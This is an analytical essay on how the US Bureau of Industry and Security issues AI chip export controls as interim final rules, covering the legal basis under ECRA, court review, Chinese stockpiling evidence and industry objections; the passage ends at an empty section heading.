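# Should US export controls on AI chips be issued as interim final rules?

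## How the controls are made and why the law allows it

The United States restricts exports of the advanced chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls and those on other commercial goods with military uses. It writes them by amending the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which determine whether an export needs a government licence, depending on the item, destination and customer.

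Since October 2022 BIS has made most of its major changes on AI chips as interim final rules. Such a rule binds companies before the public has commented on it, whereas American agencies usually take comments first. The practice has outlasted a change of president. BIS filed an interim final rule on remote access to advanced chips on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

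The EAR impose many of their controls through two lists. The Commerce Control List describes items by their technical features, and in October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added entry 3A090 for high-performance AI chips. The Entity List names foreign parties who generally may not receive American exports. BIS also claims jurisdiction over some goods that foreign factories make with American technology, software or tools. It wrote two of these "foreign direct product" rules for advanced computing in October 2022, and *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added more for chipmaking equipment. A change to the EAR can therefore bind a manufacturer that has never shipped anything from the United States.

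### Two ways to make a rule

Most federal agencies make rules under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946. The agency first publishes a nonbinding draft, called a proposed rule, in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Anyone may then comment. The agency considers the comments and decides whether to adopt, change or drop the draft. If it goes ahead, it publishes a final rule with its reasons and its answers to the significant comments. The rule normally cannot take effect until at least 30 days after it is published. Lawyers call this procedure notice and comment.

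Courts enforce notice-and-comment requirements and can strike down an entire rule if the agency skips a step or reaches a conclusion they find arbitrary. The law professors Claussen and Meyer (2025) report in *The Trump Admin's Attempt to Redefine a 'Foreign Affairs Function'* that courts set aside agency action in 192 of 246 challenges during the first Trump administration, mostly on such grounds. The figure covers only actions that were challenged in court, so it doesn't measure how often agencies get rules wrong. But it does give agencies that must use notice and comment a reason to take the process seriously.

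Officials settle the text of an interim final rule within the government, then publish it with full legal force. They set a deadline for comments at the same time and may revise the rule in response. The rule is "final" because it has legal effect and "interim" because the agency expects to return to it.

The first of the chip rules, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), shows how quickly controls can take effect. BIS released it on 7 October 2022, and the controls on chipmaking equipment took effect that day. Limits on what Americans could do to support advanced chip production in China followed on 12 October. The Federal Register printed the rule on 13 October. The remaining provisions, including the new foreign direct product rules, took effect on 21 October. BIS accepted comments until 12 December, when every part of the rule had been in force for more than seven weeks.

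BIS can set a compliance date weeks or months after a rule takes legal effect. Companies do not have to follow the rule until that date, which gives them time to adjust their contracts and screening. They may also have time to comment before they must comply, although BIS will already have made its decision. No law requires BIS to replace an interim final rule with a final rule. In December 2024, BIS was still reviewing comments on rules from October 2023.

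### What Congress took away

The legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), under which BIS controls exports. Paragraph (a) of its section on administrative procedure (section 1762, codified at 50 U.S.C. 4821) exempts "the functions exercised under this subchapter" from sections 551, 553 through 559, and 701 through 706 of title 5 of the U.S. Code.

Those sections cover nearly all of the APA. Section 553 requires agencies to propose a rule, take comments, state their reasons and wait 30 days before the rule takes effect. Sections 701 to 706 give people a right to sue over agency action and set the standards judges use to review it. The other listed sections mainly cover definitions, hearings and licensing decisions. Congress left in place section 552, the Freedom of Information Act, which also requires agencies to publish rules of general application. BIS must therefore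 still publish its rules, but it does not have to seek comments first. The two exceptions in paragraph (a) concern penalties against particular parties, not rulemaking.

Exempting BIS from section 553 and removing the right to sue matter more together than either would alone. With only the exemption, BIS could have skipped the comments, but a chip company could still have asked a judge to strike down the rule as arbitrary. If Congress had removed only the right to sue, BIS would still have owed the public a comment period, but nobody could have enforced that duty in the ordinary way.

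Section 1762(c) requires the President to notify the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee in advance of any proposed amendment to the EAR, and to explain its intent and rationale. Congress set no minimum period for this notice and gave the committees no power to block the amendment. The section does not require notice to companies, allied governments or the public.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets out its legal position in a standard paragraph towards the end of a rule's preamble. A good example is in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule of 16 January 2025 on how chip factories should vet their customers. BIS cites section 1762 and writes that the section "on its own provides sufficient authority for such an exemption". It then adds, as an independent ground, the APA's foreign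 affairs exemption, 5 U.S.C. 553(a)(1), which exempts rules involving a military or foreign affairs function from notice and comment and from the delay in taking effect. The paragraph ends: "Nonetheless, BIS is accepting comments on this IFR."

The Regulatory Flexibility Act makes agencies analyse how their rules affect small businesses, but only when the law requires a proposed rule. Since none was required here, BIS concluded in the next paragraph of the preamble that it owed no such analysis, "and none has been prepared". It did publish paperwork estimates under a different statute. For the January 2025 rule, these came to 375 more licence applications a year, plus 1,704 other submissions taking 385 hours in all. The estimates cover time spent on forms but not lost sales, redesigned products or legal advice, which are probably the costs a small chip designer would care about most.

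### Why BIS need not justify its haste

Other agencies issue interim final rules, but they usually rely on the APA's good-cause exception. Under 5 U.S.C. 553(b)(B), an agency may skip notice and comment if it finds that they would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". It must include that finding in the rule, with a brief statement of reasons. A challenger can argue in court that the emergency was not real, or that the agency created it by waiting too long, and a judge who agrees can set the rule aside.

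Section 1762 does not require BIS to find that a control is urgent, and its exemption covers a minor technical correction as fully as a response to a sudden threat. BIS often gives reasons for moving fast, as in 2022, when it cited immediate concerns about China's intentions. Those reasons bear on whether moving fast was wise, but the rule would be valid without them.

An agency relying on the foreign affairs exemption need not show urgency, but the rule must really involve a foreign affairs function, and the APA's provisions on court review still apply. If BIS had only this ground, companies could dispute in court both whether the exemption applied and whether the rule was reasonable. Because BIS also has section 1762, the exemption serves mostly as a backup.

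Congress removed the requirement that BIS propose a rule first, but the agency may still follow that ordinary procedure whenever it chooses.

### The exception for emerging technologies

Section 1758 of ECRA, codified as *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, does require public comment. It sets up a standing process, which must "include a notice and comment period", for several departments to identify new technologies that are "essential to the national security of the United States". Officials must weigh how far the technology has developed abroad, how controls would affect its development at home, and whether controls would slow its spread.

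Advanced AI chips look like an obvious candidate for control under section 1758, and BIS considered that route in October 2022. Citing the "urgent need" to counter China's actions, BIS wrote that it would not publish the equipment controls as a section 1758 rule, because that would require notice and comment. It relied on its general powers under ECRA instead. BIS can therefore avoid the comment requirement by choosing another power in the same statute. Congress wrote section 1758 as an additional duty to look for new technologies and did not make it the only way to control them, though one can fairly object that this leaves little of the comment requirement.

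Even section 1758 requires a comment period only for identifying a technology. Once officials have identified one, the Commerce Secretary may impose interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". BIS does this by sending a particular company an is-informed letter, a notice that certain exports now need a licence, without publishing a rule. BIS gave itself a similar power over some foreign-made goods in its January 2025 rule. An official may give the notice orally if a written version follows within two working days.

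### What the 1979 Act said

The Export Administration Act of 1979, ECRA's predecessor, was clearer about how these rules should be made. It had the same exemption from the APA, but section 13(b), in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review*, also recorded the intent of Congress that "to the extent practicable" export controls "be issued in proposed form with meaningful opportunity for public comment". Where a control took effect at once, Congress wanted the public to be able to comment afterwards and the department to reissue the rule in final form after fully considering the comments.

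Section 13(b) of the 1979 Act essentially described an interim final rule, with a duty to issue a final rule later. Congress repealed most of that Act in 2018. Section 1762 of ECRA keeps the Act's exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act's rulemaking requirements but has no counterpart to section 13(b).

The omission had a limited effect. Section 13(b) was a statement of intent with a large qualification, and the exemption next to it kept exporters from enforcing it through the APA. But when Congress left it out in 2018, critics lost an official preference they could cite against the agency, and a lawyer defending BIS today can point out that Congress had the old wording in front of it and did not reuse it.

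The exemption is much older than either statute. In *Judicial Review under the Export Administration Act of 1979*, Cordell traced part of its rationale to the debates over the Export Control Act of 1949. The reasoning was that the executive can act quickly abroad and that judges have little expertise in foreign policy. Cordell accepted this for large policy judgements but thought it a poor reason to exempt everyday decisions on licences and product classifications from review. Cordell argued that the prospect of review would push the department to draft its regulations more clearly and document its decisions more carefully. A bill then before Congress would have opened the department's actions to ordinary review, but Congress kept the exemption in ECRA nearly three decades later.

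### What a court can still do

Judges retain some oversight. In 2020 the Commerce Department added Changji Esquel, which operates a spinning mill in Xinjiang, to the Entity List over alleged forced labour. The company disputed the finding and sued, arguing that ECRA allowed listings for threats such as weapons proliferation and terrorism, but not for human rights abuses. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the denial of a preliminary injunction in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo*, an opinion written by Judge Katsas (2022).

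The opinion confirms that ECRA bars claims under the APA. What remains is ultra vires review, in which a plaintiff argues that an agency has stepped outside its legal powers altogether. The plaintiff must show three things:

- Congress ruled out review by implication, without doing so expressly.
- No other procedure exists for reviewing the claim.
- The agency plainly exceeded its powers and acted "contrary to a specific prohibition in the statute that is clear and mandatory".

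Katsas decided the case on the last of these. An ordinary mistake in reading the statute is not enough, and the court defers even more to the executive on foreign policy and national security. Katsas repeated an earlier judge's comparison of such claims to a "Hail Mary pass", the long, desperate throw at the end of an American football game. He also doubted that an agency's breach of its own regulations could ever support such a claim.

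An exporter who challenges an interim final rule in court would probably lose. The lack of a comment period cannot violate a clear and mandatory command, because section 1762(a) removes the requirement to take comments. A failure to notify the two committees might come closer to a violation, but a company would struggle to show that it may sue over a duty owed to Congress. An exporter who argued that BIS should have used section 1758 would have to point to words in ECRA that make that section exclusive. The court in *Changji Esquel* refused to infer a similar limit from the provision on the Entity List, and it read the Secretary's general power to take other necessary actions broadly.

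Ultra vires claims occasionally succeed. Cordell describes *Dart v. United States*, in which an exporter was accused under the 1979 Act of sending machinery to Czechoslovakia without a licence. An administrative law judge dismissed the charges, but a senior Commerce official reversed that decision, fined Dart $150,000 and imposed a 15-year export ban. The statute allowed the official to "affirm, modify, or vacate" the judge's decision, and the D.C. Circuit held that reversing it was none of these. A winning claim therefore needs a similarly clear breach. Even then, Cordell noted, the court only sends the matter back to the agency, which may reach the same result by the correct route. Constitutional claims also remain possible, but Cordell expected few, since nobody has a general constitutional right to trade abroad.

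### The Secretary of State's determination

In 2025 the government tried to widen the foreign affairs exemption for every agency. In a determination signed on 21 February and published in the Federal Register (2025) on 14 March, Secretary of State Marco Rubio declared that all federal efforts to control the movement of people, and the transfer of "goods, services, data, technology, and other items", across US borders are a foreign affairs function under the APA.

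Claussen and Meyer expect courts to reject a broad reading of the APA's foreign affairs exemption. Judges have read the exemption narrowly since 1946, and the Supreme Court has recently made clear that courts, not agencies, decide what a statute means. If the exemption covered every rule with a cross-border element, it would include ordinary regulation of food and telecommunications.

The dispute over Rubio's determination has little practical effect on chip controls. BIS relies mainly on section 1762, and it was already citing the foreign affairs exemption in January 2025, before Rubio signed the determination. If the courts threw out the determination, BIS could issue its next interim final rule on the same legal basis as the last one.

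### The rules from October 2022 to January 2025

The table lists the main rules of the period, with the comment deadlines BIS first set. BIS issued two rules in October 2023. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023) covered advanced chips, and *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023) covered the equipment for making them. Comments on both were due on 18 December (Baker McKenzie, 2023), but BIS extended the deadline three days before that date in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items; Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Federal Register, 2023). BIS also moved the deadline for the December 2024 rule to 14 March 2025. The table omits an April 2024 rule that mainly made corrections and clarifications.

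| Rule | Issued | Effective | Compliance date | First comment deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment | 7 Oct 2022 | 7, 12 and 21 Oct 2022 | No separate date | 12 Dec 2022 |
| Advanced chips; chipmaking equipment (two rules) | 25 Oct 2023 (publication) | 17 Nov 2023 | No separate date | 18 Dec 2023 |
| Foreign direct product rules and high-bandwidth memory | 2 Dec 2024 | 2 Dec 2024 | 2 or 31 Dec 2024, by provision | 31 Jan 2025 |
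| AI Diffusion Rule | 13 Jan 2025 | 13 Jan 2025 | 15 May 2025; some provisions Jan 2026 | 15 May 2025 |
| Due diligence by chip factories | 16 Jan 2025 (publication) | 16 Jan 2025 | 31 Jan 2025 | 14 Mar 2025 |

The AI Diffusion Rule had by far the longest gap between taking effect and requiring companies to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave companies 120 days from publication to comply, and a year for three of the rule's paragraphs, according to its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Comments were due on the day compliance began, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025), so BIS could not have read them all before the main duties applied.

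It was also the most ambitious of these rules. It covered both chips and model weights, the numerical values that an AI model learns in training (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2025). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), exporters would have needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with a broad exception for 18 close partners such as Japan and the United Kingdom. China and other arms-embargoed countries would have remained under tight restrictions, and all other countries would have faced limits on computing power. The weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, would have needed a licence for the first time. Companies never had to comply, because BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the main compliance date,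 that it would not enforce the rule.

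## The case for acting first and taking comments afterwards

Congress lets BIS impose export controls before taking comments from companies, but whether it should do so is a separate question. There are four arguments in favour. First, a published draft would tell buyers what to stockpile and how long they have. Second, Congress deliberately exempted export controls from the usual requirement to take comments first. Third, the drafts draw on intelligence and talks with allies that officials cannot make public. Fourth, BIS still takes comments after issuing a rule, so it can fix mistakes later. The case depends mostly on the stockpiling argument, which can be partly tested against trade figures.

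Many supporters of the controls defend only their content. In a January 2025 fact sheet quoted by The National (2025), the White House praised the AI Diffusion Rule for spreading American technology while constraining "countries of concern". The same week, Alan Estevez, who ran BIS as Under Secretary of Commerce, argued that China was already trying to replace foreign technology before the controls existed. Both points would apply equally to a rule that BIS had first proposed for comment. The defence of the procedure comes from the preambles to BIS's rules, some remarks by Estevez and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, and, less directly, researchers who wanted the controls to take effect sooner.

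### What Congress chose

BIS says little about Congress in its preambles beyond citing the exemption, but the statute supports a fuller argument. Congress required a comment period in one part of ECRA but not for ordinary controls, so legislators evidently considered who should be heard and when. They also had nearly four decades of experience with a similar exemption.

This is a good answer to anyone who calls the practice a loophole, but a weaker one to anyone who thinks BIS uses the exemption too often, because BIS doesn't have to use it.

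### Intelligence and allies

Three weeks after the first chip rule came out, Estevez explained its timing in the think tank CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022). He said the United States had moved before its allies because "we felt we needed to" for national security. He also stressed that BIS had analysts who held the highest clearances and worked with the intelligence agencies.

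Classified evidence complicates a comment period. If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets a performance threshold because of what it knows about a Chinese weapons programme, it may be unable to explain why a company's proposed alternative is too loose. But BIS already gives public reasons for its interim final rules, and it could publish the same reasons with a draft. In the preamble to its December 2024 rule, for example, it cited "substantial open source and unclassified information" about China's response to the equipment controls. BIS could therefore usually publish a draft for comment while withholding the classified evidence.

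The diplomatic argument is stronger. In October 2022 the administration wanted the Netherlands and Japan, home to major makers of chipmaking equipment, to adopt matching controls. According to Estevez, allies kept asking the United States to show "skin in the game", and officials saw the rule as a first sign of that commitment. A draft that American companies could still lobby to weaken would presumably have earned less goodwill.

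Yet Estevez also said that the rule had surprised neither the allies nor allied firms with factories in China, and that most of it was not a complete shock to industry. Officials had evidently discussed the plan with selected outsiders. The people they had not told were probably those without contacts at the Commerce Department, along with the general public.

### Fixing mistakes later

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) left some room for error in the October 2022 rule. Goods already on their way to port on 7 October could still leave under the old terms until 7 November. A temporary licence, valid until April 2023, let companies based outside China and other restricted countries keep assembling and testing chips in China for customers elsewhere. BIS asked for comments on that licence and on whether to control a broader or different set of chips.

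Estevez told CNAS that BIS had expected unintended effects and had created the temporary licence partly to address them. He conceded that the limits on Americans' support for Chinese chip production had surprised many people. He said BIS was writing guidance to clarify that these limits were aimed at decision-makers, not "the billing clerk". An agency can make that kind of fix within weeks, with or without a comment period.

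Raimondo defended the AI Diffusion Rule in similar terms. Export Compliance Daily reported that she hoped the incoming Trump administration would take "full advantage" of the 120-day comment period and expected that it might change the rule as a result. This is the clearest defence by a senior official of a procedure in which the outgoing government acts first and the public and the next government correct the rule afterwards.

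The argument depends on BIS keeping an open mind. But in early December 2022, days before comments on the first rule were due, Estevez said he expected no significant revisions, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing ‘Better’ End-Use Checks in China* (2022). A later amendment also cannot restore a sale that a company has already lost. The case for correcting rules afterwards depends on whether comments did change them, which can be checked in the record.

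### Buying before the deadline

An export control works only on goods that have not yet shipped. If BIS publishes a draft rule, a Chinese company can see which products it will soon be unable to buy, then order several years' supply before the rule takes effect. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, which the think tank CSIS wrote after the December 2024 rule, describes stockpiling as China's first tactic against export controls. Huawei had built up a multiyear stock of American chips before the United States tightened its restrictions in 2020. CSIS counted the delay between the United States making its intentions clear and issuing binding rules among the greatest weaknesses of the American approach.

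The nearest thing to a trial of a published proposal happened abroad. In June 2023 the Dutch government announced restrictions on chipmaking equipment, which took effect on 1 January 2024. Chinese buyers thus had about six months' notice, and Japan was tightening its controls in the same year. Imports rose steeply:

- In June and July 2023 China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment, up 70% from a year earlier, according to Financial Times figures in Tom's Hardware's *China Imports $5 Billion Worth of Chipmaking Tools*.
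- In the third quarter imports rose 93%, and those of lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, rose nearly fourfold (TechNode (2023), citing Nikkei).
- In November imports of Dutch chipmaking equipment were up tenfold, the South China Morning Post reported. China bought 42 lithography systems that month from all countries.

The economist Sander Tordoir, in the Centre for European Reform's *China’s soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*, attributed the surge in China's imports from the Netherlands to buying "before the drawbridge gets pulled up". ASML, a Dutch company, makes nearly all of the most advanced lithography machines.

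These figures probably overstate the effect of the announcement. TechNode put delivery times for the machines at six months to a year, so much of what arrived in the third quarter had been ordered before June. The buyers may have been reacting to the American rule of October 2022, or just building factories. Imports grew by only 14% in 2023 as a whole, to nearly $40 billion, according to Bloomberg's count, cited in TrendForce's *China’s Chip Equipment Imports Surge 14% to Nearly USD 40 Billion* (2024). Hsiao's narrower count, in *China imports over 400 lithography machines from the Netherlands*, excludes equipment for making wafers and displays and puts growth at 46%.

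The buying also continued after the deadline. In January and February 2024, China's imports of Dutch lithography systems were 44.8% lower than in the previous quarter but 256% higher than a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's chipmaking tool purchases skyrocket*. Much of this was equipment for making older types of chips, which the controls did not restrict.

The best evidence of stockpiling comes from companies that sell chipmaking equipment. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* reports that in July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM, another equipment maker, expected Chinese purchases to fall because customers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought. Companies that were only expanding their factories would have had less reason to buy machines faster than they could install them. CSIS concluded that Chinese firms had bought equipment earlier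 than they otherwise would have, but it also found that Chinese demand was growing strongly long before the controls.

An American interim final rule could not by itself have prevented purchases from Dutch and Japanese firms. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that those countries often adopt matching controls six months later or not at all, and that Chinese companies use the gap to order years' worth of equipment. Issuing a US rule quickly therefore achieves less when allies are slow to match it.

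### The memory-chip rush of December 2024

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. BIS restricted its sale to China in a rule issued on 2 December 2024 but gave companies until 31 December to comply. Patel and colleagues, who write for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimate that Samsung supplied China with 11.4 million stacks of HBM in all, 7 million of them in the month before the deadline. According to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory*, that month's shipments were probably worth more than $1 billion.

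Memory supply limits how many AI chips Huawei can make. SemiAnalysis estimated that China's total stock of 13 million stacks, from all suppliers, was enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. At that ratio, the 7 million stacks would be enough for about 860,000, more than the 805,000 Ascend chips of all types that it expected Huawei to ship in 2025.

The 7 million figure is an analyst's estimate, and the article at one point ties the rush to the whole quarter instead of the month. Demand for HBM was also growing for ordinary commercial reasons. But a deadline explains a burst of this size in the final weeks much better than general growth does. Of the three episodes, this one is the strongest evidence for the stockpiling argument. It also counts against BIS's practice, because the agency chose to leave those 29 days open in an interim final rule.

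### Servers bound for Malaysia

The evidence from before the AI Diffusion Rule's compliance date, 15 May 2025, is much weaker. Malaysia imported $2.74 billion of graphics processors, the type of chip most used for AI, in April 2025. It imported $6.45 billion from January to April, compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025). Tom's Hardware linked the accelerating purchases of AI hardware to the approaching compliance date.

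Official figures fit that reading. Malaysia's imports of capital goods, a category that includes much more than servers, rose 114.1% year on year in April, according to the Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Malaysia External Trade Statistics* (2025). The increase shrank to 63.7% in the department's May release and 21.8% in its June release. Importers no longer had a reason to hurry once BIS gave up enforcing the rule in mid-May.

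But other factors may also have raised exports that spring. Buyers were stockpiling electronics ahead of possible American tariffs, according to a Reuters report carried by Profit, *Taiwan’s exports surge nearly 30% as tech buyers rush ahead* (2025). A Taiwanese official quoted by the Taipei Times (2025) attributed Malaysia's rise as an export market to the realignment of global supply chains. The server makers Wiwynn and Super Micro had recently expanded production in the Malaysian state of Johor, and TrendForce described a boom in local data centres. Taiwan's published trade data also put AI servers in the same category as cheap laptops. The figures are consistent with a rush to beat the rule, but they cannot show how large it was or whether any of the equipment went on to China.

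The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had also reduced the incentive to buy chips early by counting exports from 13 January 2025 onwards against each country's allocation of computing power. Early purchases would therefore have used up some of Malaysia's later allowance, although an individual company could still gain by buying before it needed a licence.

### How much time each procedure gives buyers

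BIS gave companies 120 days to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule after publishing it, which makes it hard to argue that a 60-day comment period is too long. Defenders of interim final rules answer that a fixed delay has a known end, whereas a proposed rule leaves the old rules in place until the agency has read the comments, settled its internal disagreements and published a final text.

To see how much this matters, suppose BIS publishes the full text on day 0 and buyers can purchase freely until they must comply. A proposed rule is open for comment for 60 days, then BIS drafts the final rule, which takes effect at once. The drafting times are illustrative.

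| Procedure | Calculation | Days left to buy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interim final rule, immediate compliance | 0 | 0 |
| Interim final rule, delayed compliance | 120 | 120 |
| Proposal, 60 days of drafting | 60 + 60 | 120 |
| Proposal, 120 days of drafting | 60 + 120 | 180 |
| Proposal, 300 days of drafting | 60 + 300 | 360 |

If BIS issues the final rule within 60 days of the comment deadline, a proposal gives buyers no more time than the AI Diffusion Rule did. Each day beyond that gives them another day to buy. If companies also needed 120 days to prepare after the final rule, the totals for the three proposals would rise to 240, 300 and 480 days, though companies could do some of that preparation while the draft was pending.

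How much the extra time weakens a control depends on the product. Samsung could apparently ship millions of memory stacks within a month, so even a short warning weakened the control a lot. But if a chipmaking machine takes six to twelve months to arrive, a buyer who ordered one on day 0 would usually miss a 120-day deadline, might just meet a 180-day one, and would very probably meet a 360-day one.

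The table counts time from publication, but buyers often act earlier. According to CSIS, Reuters reported in late July 2024 that controls on HBM were likely, which gave Chinese companies about 150 days before compliance began on 31 December. A proposal with 60 days of comment and 90 days of drafting would have given them the same amount of time. By early August, Huawei, Baidu and several start-ups were already stockpiling Samsung's HBM, according to Reuters (*Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs*, Dawn, 2024). China had accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of the year (TechNode, 2024). The memory maker CXMT had reportedly begun buying HBM equipment in February, soon after American commentators named it as a logical next target.

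Defenders can fairly reply that a rumour is less useful to a buyer than a published rule. In the summer of 2024, nobody outside government could be sure of the technical threshold or the deadline. By SemiAnalysis's figures, about 61% of Samsung's HBM deliveries to China came after BIS had published both. Some of those deliveries may have filled earlier orders, but the pattern suggests a published rule with a deadline prompts far more buying than press reports do.

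This supports immediate compliance for goods that sellers can ship quickly to the buyers BIS wants to stop. It gives much less support to the AI Diffusion Rule, because most of that rule's new licensing applied to countries other than China, and BIS itself had accepted four months of further buying. The interim procedure saved only the drafting time BIS would have needed beyond 60 days if it had proposed the rule first and made the final version effective immediately.

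## The case for proposing the rules first

Most public objections to the way BIS makes chip rules concern the AI Diffusion Rule. Between December 2024 and April 2025, trade associations, two large technology companies and several members of Congress attacked its content and the lack of a published draft. They thought the procedure was unwise, mainly because officials had written a complicated rule without consulting the industry and were issuing it just before a change of president. None of them identified a law that BIS had broken. The companies also expected to lose sales, so they wanted a delay partly for commercial reasons. The critics' arguments apply much more strongly to a worldwide licensing system than to a narrow ban on sales to China.

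### What the objectors asked for

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), whose members include Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, made the clearest request. On 7 January 2025 its chief executive, Jason Oxman, asked Commerce Secretary Raimondo to issue any such controls as a proposed rule, according to Freifeld's *Tech group urges US to halt rule that would limit global access*. A day earlier, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents almost the whole American chip industry by revenue, had said it wanted President Biden either to propose the rule or to leave the policy to Donald Trump, Data Center Dynamics reported.

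BIS issued the rule on 13 January. John Neuffer, chief executive of the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), complained in *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025) that BIS had acted "without any meaningful input from industry". SIA, ITI and four other associations, whose members include manufacturers and exporters, wrote to Biden the same day. In their letter, the National Foreign Trade Council's *Export Controls Rulemaking* (2025), they accused the administration of an "unprecedented abandonment of time-honored regulatory norms" and asked Biden to stop publishing rules made this way. They said agencies were not following federal rulemaking processes, but they cited no statute, and ECRA exempts BIS from the process they meant.

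Five associations, again including SIA and ITI, had come closest to a legal objection on 20 December, in SIIA's *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework* (2024). They understood that the government had labelled the draft "not economically significant", although the AI industry was worth many times the $200 million threshold in an executive order on regulatory review. They argued that the government would have to let the public participate above that threshold. The threshold applies to a rule's yearly effect on the economy, not the size of the industry, but worldwide licensing of AI chips could easily have exceeded it. Even so, an executive order does not override an exemption that Congress wrote into a statute.

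Oracle and Nvidia objected mostly to the rule's content. Oracle buys large numbers of AI chips for its cloud computing business. Its executive vice president had already attacked the draft's content in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* (Glueck, 2024). In a second post, *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (Glueck, 2025), he complained that there had been no consultation and that an interim final rule is "not interim at all". He wanted BIS to limit its controls to dangerous uses and the largest data centres, but he did not ask for a proposed rule. Nvidia had over 80% of the market for graphics processors (Fortune, 2025). Ned Finkle, one of its vice presidents, called the rule a "regulatory morass, drafted in secret and without proper legislative review". He asked for a return to earlier policies, not for a comment period.

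The first complaint in Congress came from Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, who led the Senate Commerce Committee. They wrote to the administration on 19 December 2024, urging it to slow down and let affected companies give their views, according to Grant's *Cantwell, Cruz*. On 9 January, Cruz added that officials had drafted the rule "in secrecy without input from Congress or American companies", as quoted in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Biden-Harris Admin Imposes New Export Controls On AI Chips*.

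By April 2025 Republicans ran the Commerce Department, and the critics in Congress wanted a different rule more than a slower procedure. Seven senators called the AI Diffusion Rule a "rushed midnight rule" and wanted Commerce to withdraw it and propose an alternative before 15 May (Office of Senator Roger Wicker, *Wicker, Colleagues Send Letter Calling for Reform to Biden AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025). That left about five weeks, hardly enough for notice and comment. Representatives McCormick and Franklin also called the rule "hastily prepared", but they too asked only for its withdrawal or redesign (Office of Rep. McCormick, 2025).

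### Facts that companies have and officials lack

The best evidence for consulting companies first is in the comments the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) filed on 15 April. The AI Diffusion Rule gave most countries the same allowance for 2025 to 2027: 790 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP), BIS's measure of computing power. The law firm ArentFox Schiff pointed out in *The Parting Blow* that India got the same allowance as the Solomon Islands.

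Chips cross several borders during manufacturing. One factory may print the circuits on a silicon wafer, and a plant in another country may cut the wafer and package the chips. SIA explained that each movement could count against the receiving country's allowance. In its hypothetical example, chips with 0.9 million TPP of real computing power used 2.7 million TPP of allowances. A country with a large packaging industry could therefore reach its limit without gaining any data centres.

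The problem came from two rules that BIS published a day apart. The due diligence rule for chip factories presumed that wafers made with advanced processes were meant for data centres, and the AI Diffusion Rule then counted them. A company that moves wafers between countries every week would probably have spotted this quickly in a draft.

SIA found smaller problems of the same kind. The rule's exception for manufacturing covered development, production and storage but not repair, so a company could need a licence to repair a chip that it could make without one. A one-for-one replacement for a broken chip could also count against a country's allowance. Glueck asked whether routine upgrades in existing data centres would count too, and how the rule would treat banks that host cloud equipment on their premises.

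Some of SIA's other objections concerned judgments rather than missing facts. For example, it protested that BIS had left Poland, Czechia and other NATO allies out of the most trusted group. Officials already knew these countries were allies, so comments on that choice would have given them opinions and perhaps a sense of the diplomatic consequences, but little technical information.

SIA supplied the same facts after BIS had issued a rule, a month before the compliance date, and defenders can cite this as evidence that companies don't need to comment first. But SIA could do so only because BIS had left a long gap before compliance. Comments on the November 2026 rule were due 60 days after it took effect (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026), and Morrison Foerster reported that the rule included major changes that had not been generally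 anticipated. BIS also announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). If people outside BIS draft its rules, its own technical staff may have less chance to catch mistakes, which would make outside comments more valuable. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), published by CSIS, described Commerce as engaging less with industry.

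A stronger objection is that companies use consultation to weaken controls, but they also lobbied under a system of interim final rules. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley, in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, blamed lobbying by Nvidia and other chipmakers for a delay of more than a year in closing a loophole in the 2022 controls. Chinese companies used the time to stockpile Nvidia's H800, a chip that the original limits did not cover. Skipping the comment period also left less of what lobbyists said on the public record, where rivals and independent experts could have challenged it.

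### Allies and ordinary buyers

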